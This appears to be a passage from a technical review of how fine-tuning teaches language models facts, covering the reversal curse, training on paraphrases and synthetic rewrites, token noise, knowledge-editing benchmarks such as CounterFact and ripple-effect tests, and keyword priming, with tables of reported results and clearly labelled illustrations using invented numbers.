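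Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for large models. A training step on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. It need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the loss on this text never depends on predicting A from B. Unlike a one-way failure, this failure is compatible with the symmetry of the first-order formula, because training on neither order helps with the other. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates show the same weakness in pretrained models.

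### Attempts to break the curse

The simplest remedy is to train on the reverse order too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that exposure to both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. It attributes reversal failures to word order and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations.

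Others change the training objective, which *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) identified as part of the cause. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on examples that each contained a sentence with a part blanked out, followed by the full sentence. They computed the loss only on the full sentence. After training on facts about invented celebrities in one order, the model correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions, compared with almost none after ordinary training. Accuracy on comparisons between nonsense words was only 16.7%.

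If the blank never covered the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset where the researchers could run this test. When the blank does cover the name, the model has to predict it from the rest of the fact, which is practice in the reverse direction. The gain is therefore closer to a result of direct training than to spillover.

The model's hidden states support the same conclusion. Even after successful training, the hidden state for a fact was far from the one for its reverse, and no simple linear rule connected the two. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, although their tests could have missed a nonlinear connection.

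Ma and colleagues come closest to obtaining the reverse direction without training on it. They added "identity bridges", statements that connect a name to itself, to the training data. In their one-layer model, these statements force training towards a W that also links each husband to his wife. They also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 invented couples. It answered almost no reversed questions correctly when trained on the forward facts alone, but about half when the bridges were included.

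This success depended heavily on the wording of the bridge and the names used. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the bridge had to read "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". That sentence never mentions Bob, but it gives the model practice in answering a "wife of" question with Alice, so it is less neutral than a plain identity. Accuracy was nearly 100% when one-token numbers replaced the names but only about 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob.

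### Rewording the prompt for a task

In many fine-tuning datasets, the prompt describes a task, such as summarising a review, and the model has to perform it on new inputs. Experiments on such tasks have tested the effect of rewording in two ways. Some reword the problems used to test a fine-tuned model, and others reword the instruction during training.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, did the first. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text, to judge whether a new piece of information makes a conclusion more or less likely. People then reworded the new information in each test problem without changing the right answer. If θ is the share of a problem's versions that the model gets right, the probability that two versions are both right or both wrong is

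$$P_C = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

A model scores 0.68 if it gets 80% of the versions of every problem right, and 1 if it gets every version right for 80% of the problems and every version wrong for the other 20%.

Consistency fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 1% of the available data to all of it. Much of this fall reflects models starting to distinguish between problems, rather than becoming more dependent on wording. The models trained on 5% or less of the data gave the same answer to every problem, so they were always consistent but right only about half the time. On one of the three datasets, the model trained on all the data was right 84.6% of the time and had a consistency of 0.901, compared with a lowest possible consistency of 0.74 at that accuracy.

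On three of four datasets, the models were more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones, which differed more from the original in words and structure. Srikanth and colleagues also found that more pretraining raised both accuracy and consistency, unlike more fine-tuning.

Rewording the instruction during training can have effects that a test on the trained task would miss. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one task and then on a second, using either the original prompt for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested each model on both tasks and on a third that it had not trained on.

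Scores on the second task were nearly the same whichever prompt the models were trained with, but scores on the other tasks varied widely. For one Llama 2 model, training with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" instead of the original prompt lowered its score on the first task by 65% and its score on the unseen task by 55%. Training with "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" raised the two scores by 91% and 52%. These are relative changes, so they can look large when the score with the original prompt is low.

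Shi and colleagues tested each model on the second task with the same prompt it had trained on, so the similar scores do not measure whether the skill carried over to another phrasing.

Prompts that preserved the first task also tended to give better results on unseen tasks. On average, the best predictor of the results was the model's loss on the correct answers, given each prompt, before training. Prompts with a lower initial loss did less damage to other tasks. Chance could explain why the scores varied together, since a training run that happened to disturb the model more would lower all its other scores, but it would not explain why a loss measured before training could predict the results.

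In a series of five text-generation tasks, choosing the prompt with the lowest initial loss modestly raised the final average score, from 35.9 to 38.2 for Llama 2 7B and from 45.1 to 45.7 for Qwen3 8B. Choosing the prompt with the highest initial loss lowered the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 1.1 points for Qwen.

To look for an explanation, Shi and colleagues compared gradients using four prompts for one task. When the prompt had a lower loss, the gradient on the trained task pointed in a more similar direction to the gradients on the other tasks, so training steps would conflict less. However, a lower loss usually also means a shorter gradient, which would disturb other tasks less even if its direction stayed the same. Comparing the full inner products of the gradients for each prompt would show how much direction and length each contribute.

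## Training on several phrasings of the same content

A model trained on one sentence learns both the content and the exact wording. Training on several phrasings of the same content should shift what it learns towards the content.

### A worked illustration

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a fact has many phrasings and that the gradient on each phrasing is the sum of two parts, each of length one. The first part is the same for every phrasing. The second is unique to that phrasing and is at right angles to the shared part and to the other phrasings' unique parts.

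By the first-order formula, a step on one phrasing raises its log-likelihood by 2η, since the squared length of its gradient is 2. An unseen phrasing gains only η, half as much, because the two gradients have only the shared part in common. If each batch instead contains n phrasings, the average gradient keeps the whole shared part but only 1/n of each phrasing's own part. Each trained phrasing then gains (1 + 1/n)η, and the unseen phrasing still gains η. The ratio of the unseen phrasing's gain to the trained one's is

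$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/n} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

So variety reduces how much of each step goes into particular wordings, but it does not raise the unseen phrasing's gain per step. This matters because training has little further effect once the model predicts its training texts almost perfectly. Suppose that happens after each trained phrasing has gained 3 nats, and the gradients stay the same until then. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

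| Phrasings in training | Trained phrasing's gain per step (nats) | Unseen phrasing's gain per step (nats) | Steps until the training loss runs out | Unseen phrasing's total gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 29 | 2.9 |

The final gain on the unseen phrasing nearly doubles, but only because training stays useful for longer. After 15 steps, the gain on that phrasing would be the same in every row. Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs are compatible with this, since the immediate gain on reworded probes was no larger after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies.

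The assumption that the two parts are equally long is arbitrary. If the gradients on any two phrasings have a cosine similarity of c, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

The illustration uses c = 0.5. If c is 0.05, an unseen phrasing gains 5% as much as a trained one after training on one phrasing, 21% after five and 56% after 24, so using many phrasings matters more than it does at c = 0.5. The formula assumes that the parts specific to each phrasing are unrelated, so 24 rewrites with the same opening and rhythm would count as fewer than 24.

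### Memorised biographies

The best-known early evidence comes from small models trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half.

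Accuracy on questions about people depended on how their biographies varied. A 124-million-parameter model that had seen one fixed biography per person 540 times had memorised the text, and predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy when reading the biography. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed on these questions.

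| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the details from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. After training on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model apparently predicted the employer from the details before it, such as the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name,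 which is all a question supplies. After training on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify almost every detail before the biography had mentioned any of them.

Shuffling the details stops the model from learning to predict a fact from the other details before it, because the name is the only context that all versions of the fact share. Substituting synonyms leaves this shortcut in place if the same details still come first.

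A model can sometimes answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one phrasing. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half the people in pretraining, models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Varying the biographies of some people also improved answers about people whose biographies did not vary. The illustration cannot explain this improvement, because the facts about the second group appeared in only one phrasing. The improvement is closer to what Jang and colleagues found when a model had already seen other facts in several request forms.

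Five versions were enough for these short, uniform biographies, but other texts may need more. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The documents were meant to resemble natural text, so their number isn't evidence that five would have been too few.

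### Stating a fact and using it

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with pretrained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It uses invented facts that mostly contradict general knowledge, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One training method repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with the usual belief.

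They then asked new questions and graded each answer twice. An answer passed lenient grading if it stated the fact, and strict grading if it reached the right conclusion. For example, they asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that gave only the metal's melting point passed lenient grading but failed strict grading.

After training on repeated statements, the models' lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict accuracy, so they could often state a fact that they failed to use. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Training for eight times as many steps on the repeated statements did not consistently improve the models' use of the facts.

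The varied examples included consequences of the fact, which might have taught the models the conclusions directly. O'Neill and colleagues therefore tried 24 prompts that only restated the fact or asked for it. These still reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Because the set mixed rewordings with questions, the result does not separate the benefit of new wording from the benefit of new forms of request.

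### Twenty facts in succession

Varied examples helped more when the model went on to learn other facts. O'Neill and colleagues trained the smaller model on twenty facts one at a time, adding each LoRA update to the weights before starting the next fact. They then asked the model about the first 19. Strict accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

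A further experiment contradicts the explanation that varied examples store a fact more durably. The researchers trained a model on one fact, then on ten others, and chose the kind of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after all this training, averaged over 24 such facts.

| Training on the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
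|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the training data for the later facts made a difference of 37.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for the first fact, which chance could explain. Training on varied examples of a fact therefore protected other facts from being forgotten, but did not help the model retain that fact itself.

The size of the updates may explain part of this. In the illustration, 24 steps on one phrasing move the weights about 1.4 times as far as 24 steps on 24 phrasings, and all of the extra movement goes into fitting the wording. O'Neill and colleagues found that repeated statements changed the weights more but did not control for the difference. A fair test would compare updates of equal size.

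Forcing the LoRA updates for different facts into more separate directions did not clearly help. Accuracy on questions that required using or combining earlier facts was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it. The updates already overlapped very little, so the constraint had little overlap to reduce.

The answers the model was trained on also mattered. In distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues tried three kinds of distillation with the same 24 varied prompts. The models kept 13% to 31% of the earlier facts, compared with 46% for supervised fine-tuning on written answers.

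### Likelihood that outlasts the answer

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still assign a statement of it a higher likelihood than it did before learning the fact. After the twenty repeated-statement updates, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases across three runs. In those cases, the statement of the fact had kept a median of 69% of the log-likelihood it gained when the model first learned it. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact learned later. The newer facts therefore seem to have replaced the older one in the model's answers without removing most of its likelihood gain.

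O'Neill and colleagues measured only one statement per fact, and some of the remaining gain may come from training on the other strange statements rather than on that fact.

Even with varied examples, training harmed the model's other abilities. Accuracy on a set of 100 general questions and tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty updates.

### Rewriting and synthetic documents

Developers often start with a small collection of documents and ask a language model to write variations. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) used 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total, and tested Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about them without showing it the texts during the test. The model scored 39.5% before this additional training, and training on the original texts alone lowered its score.

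The study's own method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then has a language model describe how pairs and groups of three are related. Training on 455 million tokens of these descriptions raised accuracy to 56.2%. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The researchers expect accuracy to level off eventually. Simple rephrasing improved accuracy more slowly, and they stopped generating rephrased text at 38 million tokens.

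Rephrasing did much better on shorter texts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used 200 Wikipedia passages and had Qwen2.5 7B write its own training data, with up to 3,200 texts per passage. The table gives accuracy on questions about the passages. Each trained model in it had 120 million tokens of training text.

| Training texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| SEAL, a generator trained with reinforcement learning | 74.2% |
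| Rephrasings | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Active Reading, with methods chosen for each document | 90.3% |
| SPA, with seven fixed prompts | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

The seven SPA prompts are instructions to write different kinds of text, including case studies, discussions and a teacher's explanation. The best result is almost as good as when the model has the passage available, which leaves little room for improvement.

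The two studies' results may differ because of the questions they used. The answers to the Wikipedia questions are phrases from short passages, so restating each sentence may be enough for a model to learn them. The other study's questions are about texts averaging 5,000 tokens and can depend on details that are far apart. EntiGraph brings such details together, while a paraphrase usually leaves them far apart.

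A gain from training on thousands of rewrites may come from the extra training rather than the variety. One comparison avoids this problem by holding the amount of text at 22 million tokens. Models trained on text from one SPA prompt scored 79.0% to 85.5%, while a mixture of all seven scored 87.7%. But a mixture of two prompts scored 88.2%, so adding more kinds of text did not always help.

SEAL rewards its generator for texts that improve the trained model's answers. It did better than SPA with only a few texts per passage, but it levelled off early because its texts had become repetitive. Tang and colleagues measured repetition by how much a compression program shrank the generated texts. SEAL's texts shrank by a factor of 19, rephrasings by 5 and SPA's by 4. In the illustration, thousands of texts with much the same wording would count as only a few phrasings.

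Accuracy also kept improving well past the number of phrasings at which the illustration would level off. It was 58.2% with five texts per passage, SEAL's original setting, and 70.7% with 27. If the shared and separate parts of the gradients were equally long, training on five phrasings would give an unseen phrasing 83% of a trained phrasing's gain. Real rewrites may have less in common than this assumes, or may repeat each other's wording. The additional training could also account for some of the improvement.

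### What rewriting costs

The computing time needed to rephrase text depends mainly on the model that does the rewriting. *RePro* (2025) compares how many hours different methods take to rephrase 72 billion tokens of pretraining text on an H100, a processor used for AI. ReWire takes 63,360 hours, WRAP takes 2,095, and RePro's own one-billion-parameter rewriter takes 727, including 29 to train it. At these rates, generating 455 million tokens would take about 400 hours with ReWire or 13 with WRAP.

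A cheaper generator can match a more expensive one. Tang and colleagues generated text for their method, SPA, with gpt-oss-120b, which costs about a fiftieth as much as the GPT-4 Turbo model used for EntiGraph. With the same number of training tokens, SPA scored 57.0% on the long-document questions, compared with 56.2% for EntiGraph. Allen-Zhu and Li also recommend using small models for rewriting, since a model can reword a text without having learned the facts in it.

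### Noise instead of new text

Another way to add variety is to corrupt the training text at random. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the input tokens but left the tokens the model must predict unchanged. In one example, the model reads "Michael ensures" instead of "Michael Chen" and still has to predict "continues". The replacements change on every pass, so the model cannot rely on one exact sequence of preceding words.

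The table compares this method with rewriting on descriptions of 24 invented companies, using Mistral 7B. Computation is in quadrillions of arithmetic operations and includes generating the text and training on it. The noise here replaces tokens with a mask symbol.

| Training method | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 20 | 13.6% |
| Original text with noise | 30 | 27.6% |
| Rephrasings | 198 | 27.4% |
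| EntiGraph documents | 295 | 36.1% |
| Rephrasings with noise | 297 | 43.4% |
| EntiGraph documents with noise | 295 | 53.1% |

Noise matched rephrasing at about 15% of the cost, and combining the two did much better than either alone. The exact tie may be a coincidence, since noise scored higher in a second comparison in the paper, 26.8% to 22.4%. Noise helped other models less. Averaged over four collections of documents, masking raised accuracy from 17.8% to 19.9% for Qwen3 14B and from 13.9% to 14.8% for Llama 2 7B.

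With Mistral, random replacement tokens gave an average accuracy of 27.7%, compared with 23.0% for words chosen to fit the context. So noise probably helps by making the exact context less reliable, not by imitating a paraphrase. Noise cannot reorder sentences or turn a statement into a question, as rewriting can, which may be why using both works better than rewriting alone. Replacing 15% to 30% of the tokens generally worked best, and accuracy fell when Pulivarthi and colleagues replaced half.

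Developers can also add noise inside the network, which requires no new text. Dropout randomly switches off activations during training, and other methods disturb the hidden states. But Jang and colleagues found that shifting the context state randomly helped much less than shifting it towards other request forms.

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, report that models could learn facts without paraphrases when the training task was to restore masked text. Some of this benefit may come from direct practice at predicting the hidden words, as it may with Coda-Forno and colleagues' similar method.

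Noise is most useful when a model trains on the same text many times. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained two small models on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text for 32 passes. Without noise, the loss on unseen text was lowest after about five passes and then rose by 2.7 to 2.8 nats. Replacing random tokens reduced that rise to between 1.6 and 2.0 nats, but lowered the minimum loss by only 0.06 to 0.13 nats. For these models, stopping early would have avoided most of the damage that the noise prevented. Pulivarthi and colleagues stopped training early and still found a large gain from noise with Mistral, so noise can do more than delay overfitting when the aim is to answer questions about a text.

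## Leakage into neighbouring and unrelated facts

Training on varied phrasings of a fact helps a model complete more wordings of it correctly. The training should also leave other facts unchanged, which is harder because a neighbouring fact can look more like the training text than a rewording does. If the training text is "The capital of X is Y", the prompt "The capital of Z is" matches its opening except for the country's name, while "The seat of government for X is" shares fewer of its words. A model that learns to give Y after any sentence about a capital will complete many rewordings correctly, but it will also give Y as the capital of every other country.

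### How editing benchmarks score reach and specificity

Researchers in knowledge editing, which aims to change single facts in a trained model, test separately whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and whether it leaves other facts unchanged. One common benchmark, zsRE, pairs each fact with a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found that testing on zsRE's unrelated facts revealed little damage. The unedited model got 24.2% of them right, and models edited with seven methods got between 23.2% and 24.9%. The unrelated facts come from a huge range of subjects, so few are close enough to the edited fact for an error to spread to them.

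Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with closer neighbours. A record reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) concerns an edit that moves Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. After the edit, the model should prefer "London" for the paraphrase "Selma Kurz took up work in", but still prefer "Vienna" for "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of". With o for the old answer and o* for the new one, the scores are

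$$\text{Paraphrase score} = \text{share of paraphrases with } P(o^*) > P(o)$$

$$\text{Neighbourhood score} = \text{share of neighbours with } P(o) > P(o^*)$$

The efficacy score makes the same comparison as the paraphrase score, but on the edited prompt. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses these definitions. The neighbours are a demanding test because the old answer is correct for each of them. For example, the edit makes "Vienna" less likely than "London" in a sentence about where one person worked, and the neighbours are sentences about other people who did work in Vienna.

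### Fine-tuning in the original tests

Meng and colleagues replaced one fact at a time with a false one in two models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Plain fine-tuning trained one layer on the false statement. Constrained fine-tuning also limited how far each weight could move. MEND uses a second network to turn the gradient into a more local update. ROME, their own method, calculates a change to one MLP matrix. Each cell in the table gives the result for GPT-2 XL, then GPT-J.

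| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 / 16.3 | 24.7 / 18.6 | 78.1 / 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 / 100.0 | 87.9 / 96.6 | 40.4 / 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 / 99.6 | 48.7 / 47.9 | 70.3 / 78.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 / 97.4 | 65.4 / 53.6 | 37.9 / 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 / 99.9 | 96.4 / 99.1 | 75.4 / 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning reached most paraphrases, but it also made GPT-J give the new answer a higher probability than the correct one for almost 90% of the neighbours. Constraining the weights protected the neighbours, but the edit then missed about half the paraphrases. In one example, after MEND edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in medicine.

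ROME's formula suggests one reason for its better specificity. It treats the matrix W as a memory that converts a key k, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model knows about that subject. Giving the key k* a new value v* changes the output for any other key k by

$$(v^* - Wk^*) \, \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

C describes how the components of the keys vary together across Wikipedia text. A plain gradient step on the same matrix, as in ordinary fine-tuning, has the same form without C⁻¹, so it changes the output for other keys in proportion to their ordinary inner product with k*. In an invented example, every key has two components. The first is 2 for all subjects, and the second is 0.5 for Kurz and −0.5 for Leibniz. A gradient step that makes the full change for Kurz also makes 88% of it for Leibniz, mostly because of the component they share.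 ROME corrects for this because C⁻¹ divides each term of the inner product by that component's average square (4 and 0.25). The terms 4 and −0.25 become 1 and −1, which cancel, so nothing changes for Leibniz.

### What later tests changed

Results from 2025 and 2026 make targeted editing look worse and fine-tuning better. *The Mirage of Model Editing* applied six methods to questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, then let the model answer freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Earlier tests had used teacher forcing and cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. A version of fine-tuning came first at 61.1%, ahead of ROME at 58.5%. Single edits had minor side effects, but the study measured these with unrelated zsRE questions, which had failed to reveal damage in 2022. After 1,000 successive edits,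 the average success rate was only about 10%.

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of fine-tuning's poor record on long series of edits to the order of training. In editing studies, researchers usually trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on and never returned to it. When Llama 3 8B learned 1,000 facts this way, it retained 51% of the first 200 and 96% of the last 200. When it trained on the whole set several times, as in ordinary fine-tuning, it retained at least 97% of every group. Accuracy on paraphrases rose from 67.2% to 91.8%.

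Their final method trains a chosen part of the model, usually one matrix in one layer, on batches of facts. After 3,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer 99.0% of the time on the edited questions and 75.8% of the time on paraphrases. Its average score on five general tests was 57.0, almost unchanged from 57.3 before editing. Choosing which layer and module to train still involved a trade-off. When larger parts of a layer were trained, the new answer carried over to more paraphrases, while training single matrices did less damage to general abilities. Early layers were best for paraphrases and later ones for preserving abilities.

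These results show that fine-tuning can add thousands of facts without making a model worse overall. They do not overturn the 2022 finding about neighbours, because general tests such as GSM8K would not reveal whether a model had started calling Robert Millikan a medical scientist.

The neighbourhood score can also miss changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that it compares only two answers, so a model can come to favour a third without its score falling. They instead checked whether the most probable next token after each neighbour prompt was the same before and after editing. They compared ten methods, none of them plain fine-tuning, and the table shows results for some of these after 2,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B.

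| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Same top token for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 10.5 | 89.3 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 11.8 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts | 97.4 | 80.3 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 74.4 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 92.3 | 83.9 | 61.2 |

MEMIT lowered the neighbourhood score by only 1.6 points but changed the top token for 23% of the neighbours. PMET's edits carried over to more paraphrases than MEMIT's but also disturbed more neighbours. EMMET came close to PMET on paraphrases while disturbing neighbours much less, so the trade-off between the two depends on the method. WISE left neighbours almost unchanged, mainly because it rarely made the edit at all. The top-token measure is also flawed, because it counts a switch from "MIT" to "Massachusetts" as a change although the fact is the same.

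High paraphrase scores don't show that the model has learned what the sentence means either. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used recent editing methods to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the edit instead stated that her mother tongue was not English, the models still completed the plain sentence with "English". All nine methods failed on negated prompts across four datasets. The edited models also did much worse when they were asked whether the new fact was true or false.

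The failure is less surprising given that these methods alter what the model computes at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux". Since the model processes text from left to right, its hidden state there is identical whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore pushes towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing could take account of "not". Fine-tuning on the whole sentence does not have this restriction, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning.

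### Facts that should change but do not

Changing one fact should also change a model's answers about some related facts. If a model learns that Prince has a new sibling, it should also change its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences, along with facts about the same subject that should stay the same. It counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of facts.

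| What the test asks | Example after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The subject described indirectly | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Another fact about the subject, which should not change | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

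CounterFact's neighbours all have different subjects from the edited fact, so they cannot reveal the damage shown in the last row. The models had answered these questions correctly before the edit, but afterwards they were right less than 40% of the time. When the prompt used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for "Prince", accuracy was at least 86.8% for every model and method. The edits carried over far less well to facts that followed from the edited one.

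When ROME failed on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it usually disrupted the model's old answer rather than leaving it in place. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of the cases examined, gave no definite answer in 45%, and wrote something wrong or unrelated in 34.5%.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than changing the weights. For LLaMA, it raised average accuracy by 29 points over ROME. As with the reversal curse, the model could often work out the consequences of a fact when the fact was in the prompt. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that accuracy generally falls as a question requires more intermediate steps.

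Cohen and colleagues did not test plain fine-tuning, but the models that O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned showed a similar gap between stating a fact and using it.

### Words that appear where they do not belong

Editing benchmarks mostly use one-sentence facts, while developers often train on longer texts. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on documents about an invented fact mentioned it too often in reply to unrelated questions. They reduced this partly by starting every document with the same marker and excluding that marker from the loss.

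Sun and colleagues studied how a single text can have this effect. They call it priming, a rise in the probability of a trained word in contexts where it does not belong. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of twelve keywords. The keywords came from four themes: colours (such as "vermilion"), places ("Tajikistan"), jobs ("electrician") and foods ("haggis"). The texts ranged from true facts through fantastical stories to words in random order.

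They tested three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and trained a separate copy of the model for each text. The text replaced one of the eight examples in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, while the rest of the training used ordinary instructions or Wikipedia. They then calculated two scores for the keyword w:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)} \qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid t)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid t)}\right]$$

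The memorisation score uses c, the words before the keyword in the training text. The priming score averages over other prompts t on the same theme.

One text about hurricanes ended by naming vermilion as the colour most often associated with joy. A model trained on it described the colour of polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin. Ren and Sutherland suspected that models reuse the answer to one training question when answering another. The vermilion result resembles this, except that the prompts about water and sand were not in the training data.

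Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of the texts, including length, readability and overall loss, to see which best predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in context before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in all three model families, in two sizes of PaLM 2 and in an instruction-tuned version.

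The design largely rules out the possibility that a high ratio only reflects a low starting probability in the test prompts. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts, so the starting probability in those prompts is the same whichever text the model trains on, and the relation still appeared within individual keywords.

Priming needs little training. Three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches, were enough for the pattern to appear. When a model was trained on two texts with different themes at once, each text caused as much priming as it did alone. The relation between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

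Priming was also much weaker, though still present, when the prompts came from another theme, such as asking about a country after training on a colour. This fits the idea that an update spreads to contexts the model represents similarly. It does not show whether similar wording or similar meaning causes the spread, because two prompts about colours both call for a colour and usually both contain the word "color".

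### What the size of the error explains

The first training step is about equally strong whether the model gave a keyword a probability of one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, because the gap between the prediction and the training text on the keyword's own token is 0.999 in the first case and 0.99999 in the second. The strong steps continue for longer with the more surprising keyword, because its probability has further to rise before the gap closes.

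These invented numbers illustrate how this could affect other prompts. Suppose that training raises the keyword's probability in the text to 0.5, and that its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rise 30% as much in another prompt about colours, where the keyword starts out rare.

| Keyword's probability in the text before training | Initial gap | Increase in log-odds | Keyword's probability in the other prompt multiplied by |
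|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 11.5 | 32 |

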